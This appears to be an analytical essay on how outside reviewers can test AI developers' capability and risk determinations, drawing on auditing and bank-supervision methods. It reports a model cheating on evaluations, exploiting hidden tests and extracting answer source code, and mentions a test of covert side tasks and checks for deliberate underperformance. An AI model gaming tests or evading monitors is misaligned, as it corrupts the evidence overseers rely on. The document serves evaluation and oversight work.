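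In the review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR lists as private evidence an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It lists no sample of transcripts. Anthropic had disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The problems meant that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was mildly reassuring. But because of them, METR also slightly raised its expectation that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. This informal projection was a reasonable response to one disclosed error, but checking a random sample of the other experiments could have produced a numerical estimate of how many had problems.

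There is no known published review in which an outsider drew a random sample of a developer's evaluation records and projected an error rate from it. The most likely exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. A reviewer with that kind of access can produce new transcripts, but can't use them to check whether the developer graded its own transcripts correctly.

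## Grading transcripts again and running evaluations again

A reviewer can check a developer's grading by grading its old transcripts again, but needs new transcripts to check whether the model would get the same score a second time. The reviewer can produce these with the developer's set-up or their own. A reviewer can also study the method on paper without running anything. These four tests cover different steps between the choice of tasks and the final decision, so a determination can pass one and fail another.

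| Test | Steps it checks | Access it needs | What a mismatch can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading old transcripts | Grading and combining grades | Transcripts with reasoning traces, original grades, grading rules | A grading error, or two defensible rules |
| Rerunning with the developer's set-up | Whether the recorded elicitation, grading and formula produce the reported score | The exact checkpoint, harness, tasks and settings; safeguards off if the developer had them off; compute | Chance, a different checkpoint, an unrecorded setting, or an error in the original |
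| Rerunning with the reviewer's own set-up | Choice of tasks and elicitation | A model close to the one the developer tested, preferably with safeguards off; reasoning traces; compute | If the score is higher, the developer may have got too little out of the model; if lower, the reviewer may have |
| Reviewing the method on paper | Choice of tasks, elicitation plan and cut-offs; in a fuller review, also the threshold's wording and the weighing of evidence | Test designs, scoring rules, internal reasoning, and staff to question | A flaw in the design, which may or may not have changed the result |

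*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. "Confirmatory" assessments check the developer's own work. They include replication testing, which reruns tests with the developer's set-up; methodology review, which examines the test design on paper; and holistic review, which examines the written argument from results to decision. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's determination on automated research are closest to holistic reviews. "Robustness" assessments use methods that the outsider chooses, so they include reruns with the reviewer's own set-up and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Regrading has no category of its own but fits best under confirmation. It is probably the way to check a score that takes the fewest resources, because the reviewer needs neither the model nor much computing power.

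Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He classes METR's tests for dangerous capabilities as generating facts, and its review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysing evidence. He suspects that the two need quite different skills, and doubts that one organisation should do both. He may be right about large reviews, but someone who has run capability tests is more likely to notice when a harness has limited a model's performance.

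Access is the main obstacle to an exact rerun. The Forum notes that replication may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the prompts and scoring rubrics, which are often hard to get. Replication can be hard even when the model is public. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, Borislav Mavrin reproduced OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, getting 60.4% against OpenAI's 60.7%. Anyone can download that model, so he could use the right checkpoint, but he first had to work out how the model called its tools, which OpenAI hadn't documented. If the site's account is right, a reviewer who skipped that step might have got a different score and wrongly blamed OpenAI.

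Reviewers who use their own set-up need less from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. But with a closed model, an outsider working alone can usually reach only the released version, with its safeguards on, which makes it harder to tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

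### One set of transcripts, three results

METR (2026) had more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. METR ran its own software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

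METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

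METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

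All three figures come from the same evaluation, so two graders could agree about what the model did in every transcript and still report results that differ by a factor of more than 20 because they score cheating differently. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed the task without cheating, while counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded. Excluding the attempts isn't neutral either. It left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

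It would be better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, as OpenAI did with the HTTPS Oracle scenario on its Cyber Range. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. If nobody can rerun the tasks, the reviewer can at least calculate the score under each reasonable rule. The choice of rule matters to the determination only if those scores fall on both sides of the cut-off.

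A grader also has to notice cheating, and the model's reasoning can be as important for this as its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning. The system detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A reviewer who received only the final answers could have missed both the cheating and the evidence about underperformance.

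### One model, two harnesses

Transcripts can also show that a low score came from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had each scored below 1%. This analysis prompted OpenAI to read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the same way.

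OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Regrading the original attempts would not have changed the score, because the model really had failed them.

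In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower one came from its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the scores down by how much reasoning effort the model used:

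| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort, so the two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. At the same effort, the Provider Adapter score is higher by 36 points at maximum and 45 points at high. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester who had only the Standard harness and turned the effort up until the score stopped rising could easily have believed that 62.7% was the model's limit.

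ARC Prize has good reasons to keep both harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

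ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but the same thing could happen on a test that does. A developer ruling out a dangerous capability needs the higher kind of score, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best. OpenAI had a strong reason to find out why its model did badly on a public leaderboard, but a developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a danger test, since a low score means fewer obligations. This difference in incentives is the best argument for letting reviewers use their own set-up as well as the developer's.

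A reviewer who uses different tasks from the developer's can also get a different result. When METR (2026) revised its suite of software tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. If a reviewer uses new tasks and a new harness together and gets a higher score, nobody can tell which one raised it. The reviewer can find out by changing one thing at a time, beginning with the developer's tasks in the new harness.

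### How far chance can move a score

Even an exact rerun rarely gives the same score, because models don't behave identically each time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two harnesses. The score from a single attempt at each problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero didn't remove the variation. Given this variation, Mavrin's match to within 0.3 points was partly luck.

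The reviewer should therefore work out how large a difference chance could produce before comparing the scores. The invented developer's model from earlier passed 180 of 500 attempts (36%). If the attempts are independent and a reviewer makes another 500, the two scores could differ by about six points through chance alone, so a rerun score of 41% would be no reason to doubt the developer. Repeating the rerun many times would only narrow the margin to about four points, because the developer's original score would still come from a single set of attempts. To narrow it further, the developer would have had to make more attempts too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives the general rule that if a model's results on the same task have a variance of σ², averaging T attempts at each task cuts that part of the uncertainty to σ²/T.

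Small differences between systems can disappear when an evaluation is repeated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one run in which an AI system led another by 0.054, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. The lead later fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares how much scores vary between set-ups with how much they vary across repeated runs of the same set-up, to distinguish real differences from noise. It includes only set-ups with at least three completed runs.

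An evaluation's average score can stay steady across runs while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a model called GLM-5.1 on 32 test points, each combining a scenario with a type of user. The overall score varied little, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But the model passed only 15 points every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied between runs. A reviewer could therefore reproduce the average closely and still disagree with the developer about which dangerous tasks the model can do.

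The problem is worst when attempts are so long and expensive that testers make only a few. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

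The success rate appears to have doubled, from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but these are very small samples. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The Wilson method, which is also standard and which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses, gives slightly narrower intervals of 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, which still overlap heavily. If the true success rate had not changed, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time.

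The newer checkpoint may well have been better. It also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. But the results on The Last Ones alone aren't enough to establish an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI also counts the steps completed, which gives more information per attempt. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

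The change of checkpoint also makes a reviewer's results harder to interpret. Suppose a developer reported 3 out of 10 and a reviewer, testing a slightly later version, got 6 out of 10. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the developer had understated the model's ability, the model had improved, or the gap was due to chance. Testing the exact checkpoint the developer used would at least rule out improvement in the model.

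A score of zero is also less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model solved any of the five scenarios then in OpenAI's Cyber Range. OpenAI ran 30 attempts, apparently at each scenario, and scored the model by its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. With 30 failures in 30 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt is about 9.5%. At that rate, at least one of 12 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The true rate was probably much lower, because the models also failed when OpenAI gave them hints, but the 30 failures alone don't show that.

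### Reviewing the method without running the model

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in that card, in August 2025. Anyone could download it and train it further, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it or add safeguards later, so the company had to assess what an attacker might turn it into as well as what it could do on release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out by training the model as an attacker might. The company trained one version on tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. The retrained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High in both areas. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High either.

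METR (2025) reviewed the method behind this conclusion but does not report any runs of its own. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from the same kind of experiment on another model, o4-mini. METR and the other outside reviewers could also question the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to elicitation and evaluation recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

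METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. By METR's count, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so an error in that test could have affected whether OpenAI rated a model High.

OpenAI made several changes in response to METR's recommendations. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model on it again. It added training data in which o3 had deliberately introduced errors into biology protocols, so that the model's retraining would more closely resemble the test. It also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that aren't available online, and reported refusals separately from failures of ability.

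METR classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the other as partly addressed. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of all 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight, probably because OpenAI included the partly addressed one. OpenAI's model card lists plots of how performance grows with the number of attempts for both biology and cybersecurity, though METR found such plots for only one evaluation. OpenAI also says it clarified its criteria for High, but METR disagrees.

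METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning cut-offs set beforehand. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had set them, so METR couldn't check whether OpenAI had set them in advance or whether the results fell below them. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each release, but would accept a developer showing updated ones to outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

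METR's review could also establish only so much about the tests themselves, because METR relied on OpenAI's published paper to judge the changes. The Forum warns that a methodology review can't catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the test. For example, the paper could have described a sound method even if OpenAI had used the wrong checkpoint.

Another outside group, SecureBio, did run the model, using its own set of tests, which included biological design tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers. It found that a retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a public model, but was less reliable than o3. This agrees with OpenAI's ranking of gpt-oss-120b and o3, and it is stronger evidence than an exact rerun would have been, because SecureBio's tests wouldn't share every flaw in OpenAI's.

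### What a perfect rerun leaves open

If a reviewer had rerun all of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss-120b and matched every score, this would have confirmed the scores but not OpenAI's claim that a model with those scores is below High.

That claim depended partly on o3. If OpenAI had been wrong to place o3 below High, scoring worse than o3 did not prove that gpt-oss-120b was below it too, and rerunning the tests on gpt-oss-120b could not have exposed the mistake. METR regarded o3 as close to the threshold. One outside reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. If OpenAI had dropped it, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only biology test on which o3 fell short by METR's count, and OpenAI added that test only during the review.

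METR's own conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond its test results. METR trusted none of its three time horizon estimates for the model, but still judged that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may be reasonable, but a reviewer couldn't test it by repeating METR's runs.

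The same score can support opposite conclusions, depending on the baseline. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model in the gpt-oss comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A reviewer could not determine which of the two figures OpenAI should have used by rerunning the test.

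## How financial auditors and bank supervisors test judgements

Company accounts contain estimates that nobody can look up, such as the cost of a lawsuit or the number of customers who will fail to repay their loans, and the managers who make them may prefer one answer to another. Financial auditors have long had to test these estimates, and proposals for auditing AI developers borrow from their work. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to answer to a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for the auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects their work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adapts the methods of companies' own internal auditors.

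### Three ways to test an estimate

The American rules for auditing accounting estimates are in PCAOB's *AS 2501*. Auditors in many other countries follow IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*. The Philippines, for example, adopted it in full as AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019). Under both standards, auditors can use one or more of three approaches: test how the company made the estimate, form an independent estimate, or check the estimate against later events.

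An example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank has lent €100,000 to each of 10,000 small businesses, or €1 billion in all. Its managers expect 3% of the borrowers to default within a year and the bank to lose 40% of each defaulted loan. They therefore set aside €12 million, called a loan-loss provision, to cover the losses.

An auditor who tests the bank's process checks its method, data and main assumptions. The auditor can check the data by comparing the bank's list of missed payments with the account statements for a sample of loans. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, but the assumptions are harder to check. Under AS 2501, an assumption deserves special attention if a small change in it would move the estimate a lot, if managers could easily manipulate it, or if it relies on something nobody can observe. The 40% loss rate is a good candidate because raising it to 50% would add €3 million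 to the provision. The auditor asks whether the bank had a reasonable basis for choosing 40%, and whether the figure fits the bank's past losses and the assumptions behind its other estimates.

An AI developer's belief that its testers elicited a model's best performance is similar, because it can change the score a lot and outsiders can't see how hard the testers tried. Other assumptions depend on what a company intends to do. Under AS 2501, auditors should consider the company's record of carrying out its stated intentions, its written plans, and its ability to act on them. A reviewer could check the same things when a developer rates a risk as low because it plans to add safeguards.

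In the second approach, the auditor forms an independent estimate, using at least some of their own methods, data or assumptions. If the auditor concludes that reasonable rates are 3.5% to 4.5% for default and 40% to 45% for loss, the provision should be between €14 million and about €20 million, and the managers' €12 million is too low. A wider range might have included the managers' figure, so both standards let the auditor include only outcomes that they have found reasonable and can support with evidence. An auditor who uses the bank's 40% loss rate must also test it, or both estimates could contain the same mistake. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a reviewer running tests with their own set-up.

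The third approach uses later events. Suppose the auditor finishes two months after the end of the year. At 3% a year, about 50 borrowers should have defaulted by then. If 80 have, the managers seem to have been too optimistic. However, later events count only to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate. If a flood in January ruined 30 of the 80, the other 50 match the managers' prediction. Fifty defaults would also fit the bottom of the auditor's range for the default rate, though hardly the top. The defaults don't yet test the 40% loss rate, because the bank may need years to recover what it can from the borrowers.

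Later evidence about an AI model can be easier to interpret than later evidence about a borrower, because a saved version of a model doesn't change the way a borrower's circumstances do. If someone gets a much better result from the same version six months later, the model probably had that ability when the developer made its decision, though the new result may have needed tools that didn't exist at the time. Under ISA 540, auditors who review past estimates aren't meant to question judgements that were appropriate given the information then available. That limit makes sense for AI developers too, since a developer can be wrong about a model and still have made a reasonable decision.

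Auditors must also consider a company's estimates together, because managers can bias each one slightly in the same direction while keeping all of them reasonable. A reviewer could likewise consider a developer's close calls together. If five calls were independent and equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the developer by chance only about 3% of the time. Real close calls are rarely independent or evenly balanced, so such a pattern would justify a closer look but would not prove bias.

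Auditors have biases too. PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff paper from May 2025, warns that they may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. According to Compliance Week, PCAOB inspectors criticised auditors' work on estimates so often that the board rewrote its rules, producing AS 2501. The IAASB is also reviewing the international standard, and its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) includes a public survey. AI reviewers would therefore be borrowing methods that financial auditors find difficult.

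### Testing a manager's review

Companies often try to catch bad estimates by having a senior manager review them, which auditors call a management review control. Suppose the bank's credit director reviews the provision every quarter and signs it. The signature shows that a review took place, but not that it was sound. PCAOB staff wrote in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that the control works. The alert responded to failings that inspectors had found in audits of companies' internal controls.

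The auditor has to find out what the director did before signing. This includes what figure she expected, how far the provision had to be from it before she asked questions, and whether she had accurate information, enough expertise, and the authority to send the estimate back. Suppose she investigates only when the provision moves by more than €5 million. A loss rate that is wrong by ten percentage points changes it by €3 million, so she would miss that error every quarter, however carefully she read the papers. The auditor can also pick a quarter in which the provision jumped and follow the director's questions through to the answers.

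Under ISA 540, an auditor can't count a control as making an estimate less risky without testing the control. The more the auditor relies on the control, the more persuasive the evidence for it has to be.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does this kind of review when it considers a Capabilities Report. A reviewer could ask which results would have made the group request more testing, and then look for occasions when it did. If a group had approved every report, its approvals alone wouldn't show whether all the reports were good or the group hadn't checked them closely.

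### How the European Central Bank re-rated 119,000 borrowers

In 2014, before becoming the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) examined 130 banks with total assets of €22 trillion. One part of this exercise, the asset quality review, tested whether the banks had correctly valued their loans and other assets at the end of 2013. Many of those values depended on a banker's judgement of whether a particular borrower would repay. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) describes how the reviewers tested those judgements.

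The ECB and national supervisors first chose more than 800 loan portfolios, looking for those most likely to contain large errors. For most banks, the chosen portfolios had to cover at least half of the lending, weighted by risk. Within each portfolio, they grouped the borrowers by risk and size, and took more files from the groups with large, risky or already troubled loans. A sample generally covered up to 20% of the portfolio's value. The review teams included supervisors, accountants and property valuers, but nobody who audited the same bank or supervised it from day to day.

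The teams examined the files of 119,120 borrowers. They looked for signs of trouble, such as missed payments, and decided whether each borrower was "performing" or "non-performing", which roughly means whether the bank could expect full payment on time. For non-performing companies, they also worked out how much the bank should have set aside, based on the company's expected income or what the bank could get by selling the assets pledged against the loan. They reclassified 6,094 borrowers as non-performing, or 12.2% of those initially classed as performing. The share ranged from 6% at German banks to 32% at Slovenian ones.

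The teams then projected their findings to the unread files in the same portfolios, group by group. They left out borrowers that they had flagged as unrepresentative, and needed the ECB's approval to override a projection. The whole review reduced the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion:

| Source of the adjustment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Borrowers' files that the teams read | €16.4 billion |
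| Projection to unread files in the same portfolios | €10.3 billion |
| Provisions that banks set by statistical model for whole groups of loans | €16.2 billion |
| Securities and derivatives that are hard to value | €4.6 billion |
| Total | €47.5 billion |

The ECB didn't extrapolate its findings to the portfolios it hadn't selected, because it had selected the riskiest ones. OpenAI similarly selected the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified.

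The total was about 0.2% of the banks' assets, but it changed the result for nine banks. The review required banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and these nine fell from above that level to below it after the ECB's adjustments.

The €47.5 billion does not measure the banks' net error, because the review's rules allowed a portfolio's total provisions to rise but not fall. A bank that had been too cautious in one portfolio got no credit for it elsewhere. The teams attributed only 8% of the increase from the file review specifically to departures from accounting standards. In some other cases, the standards allowed several approaches and the ECB had prescribed the one it favoured, so an adjustment did not always mean that a bank had broken the rules. A reviewer of AI determinations should likewise distinguish between finding that the developer misapplied its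 own safety framework and finding that the reviewer would have been stricter.

Before the review, banks had different rules for calling a loan non-performing. Applying a single definition raised the total of non-performing loans by €54.6 billion, which was 40% of the overall increase. The file review and its projection added the other €81.3 billion.

The teams used the second of the auditor's three approaches for provisions that banks set by statistical model. They built 765 simple "challenger models" and compared the results with the banks' figures. If a challenger's figure was 5% to 10% higher and the team saw good reasons for the gap, it left the bank's figure alone. If the gap was above 10%, the team investigated. For the invented bank with its €12 million provision, the team could have accepted the provision if the challenger's figure was €12.9 million, but would have investigated if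 it was €14 million. Because the ECB had fixed these margins, an outsider could check whether a team had kept to them, which is much harder with a judgement described only as holistic.

The reviewers sometimes had no better estimate than the banks' own. Some German banks based their provisions for shipping loans on forecasts of the ships' long-term earnings, which the ECB doubted anyone could forecast reliably. It added safety margins for the review, but said it was not judging the use of such forecasts in the banks' accounts. Adding these margins resembles classifying an AI model as a precaution.

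### When qualified reviewers disagree

If a reviewer and a developer read the same evidence differently, the reviewer may be wrong. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a noise audit, which can show how much a judgement depends on who makes it. Several qualified people judge the same case files independently, and the organisation measures how far apart their answers are.

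At one insurance company, underwriters set prices for the same set of realistic cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, whereas executives had expected about 10%. If one underwriter chose €8,000, another might easily have chosen €14,000. The company could learn from this comparison that its prices depended heavily on which underwriter got the case, even if neither price was correct.

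Even with detailed instructions, a single reading of a file by a qualified team does not seem very reliable. The ECB's teams had a published manual and almost 3,800 answers to questions about it, yet ECB staff queried about 50,000 files, and the teams changed about 22,000 of them, or 18% of all the files. Some of these changes probably corrected missing or mistaken data, and the ECB staff could see the teams' answers before challenging them, so this was not a noise audit.

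A noise audit of a risk determination would be fairly cheap. A reviewer could give six specialists the wording of the threshold, the test results and a set of transcripts, but not the developer's conclusion. Each would independently estimate the probability that the model meets the threshold. If their estimates ranged from 20% to 90%, either the wording or the evidence would be too weak to settle the question, and the developer's decision would depend heavily on who made it.

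Close agreement would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove the six right, since they might have similar training or all rely on the same flawed test. The ECB found something similar when it compared the discounts banks expected to take when selling collateral pledged by large companies. In one country the average discount was 8.1%, against 17.2% across all the countries in the review. Someone comparing banks only within that country would have seen little wrong with a discount of 8%. After the ECB's challenges, the country's average rose to 12.7%. Local conditions may explain the remaining gap.

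### What banks have that AI developers lack

These methods may not transfer well to AI developers, which aren't much like banks. A bank has thousands of similar loans, a written standard for rating them, and defaults that eventually expose its mistakes. A developer makes few determinations and keeps revising its thresholds, and everyone hopes to avoid the catastrophes that would expose its mistakes. Reviewers also have less time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, and says assurance about a model is likely to go out of date faster than assurance about a company's governance.

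The small number of determinations matters least, because none of the three ways of testing an estimate requires a large population. ISA 540 covers one-off estimates, such as the outcome of a lawsuit, and acknowledges that some estimates never have an outcome. An auditor can retrace how a company valued a single lawsuit, ask another lawyer to value it, and see whether the parties settle before the audit ends. Only sampling and projection need many similar items, and the transcripts from a single determination provide them.

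Changing thresholds are a bigger problem, which auditors can partly solve. When a company changes its method, AS 2501 requires the auditor to find out why and decide whether the change was appropriate. Someone reviewing an AI developer can do the same, and can also apply the old and new wording to the same model, much as the ECB counted non-performing loans under both the old definitions and the new one. This comparison works only if both versions are clear enough to apply. If a threshold depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help, the specialists in a noise audit may disagree under either version.

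The lack of outcomes is the most serious difference. The ECB's teams didn't wait for borrowers to stop paying before reclassifying them. Only 8% of the reclassified borrowers had payments more than 90 days late, while 44% had obtained easier terms because they were struggling and 37% had too little income to cover their debt payments. A reviewer of AI models can also look for early signs, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack. But lenders have seen many struggling borrowers default, so they have some idea of how well each sign predicts it. Nobody has comparable experience of how test scores relate to catastrophes.

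Reviewers can check cybersecurity determinations against some later events, such as the attack on Hugging Face and other real intrusions, but they have almost no such events for determinations about biological weapons.

Bank supervisors have faced the same gap. In 2014, fines and legal settlements were a growing source of losses for banks, and the ECB considered whether to project them. Even with 6,000 people and access to the banks' files, it decided not to do so systematically, because future fines were highly uncertain and it had little relevant history. Instead, it tested the process by checking the banks' policies for setting money aside against legal risks, and asked for improvements where it found those policies deficient.

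## A worked case: Anthropic's ruling on automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its best model could not automate research and development. In August it decided that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. METR reviewed both determinations. It accepted the first but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. On the second, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

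### What Anthropic had to go on in February

The first determination appears in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals of its own, people might lose control of it. Anthropic focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields.

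Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating R&D in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore "very low". The company made a stronger claim in the summary of the same document, where it described the model as "far from" that point.

To support this conclusion, Anthropic asked an easier question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. A model that can't do the most junior research job presumably can't do all the others. Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence:

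| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard coding problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the cut-off of 0.6 for ruling out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold |
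| Tracking how fast Anthropic's models improve | Progress "relatively steady" over about a year, with low confidence |

Neither set of research tasks could support a rule-out any longer. The first left the model little room to fail. On the second, a score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that the model fell short of an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.013 above that. This doesn't show that the model equalled one, because the margin was small and the cut-off came from the task designer's judgement. But a developer that rules something out despite a score above its own cut-off needs good evidence from somewhere else.

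The coding problems provided little evidence. Some of the problems the model failed may have been faulty, given what OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark, and fixing software is only part of research. Anthropic admitted that its case was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. The survey was therefore the main support for the determination.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked the 16 whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4 researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). It included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance because its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. Some of the staff had used versions of the model from before the final checkpoint.

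Staff said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. They credited it with "raw power" but thought it lacked taste and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR obtained the list of questions and some details of how Anthropic had followed up the answers, and reported what it learned in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The lowest available answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 respondents had first chosen a different answer.

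Anthropic contacted those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question Anthropic had meant to ask. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model fell short, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer.

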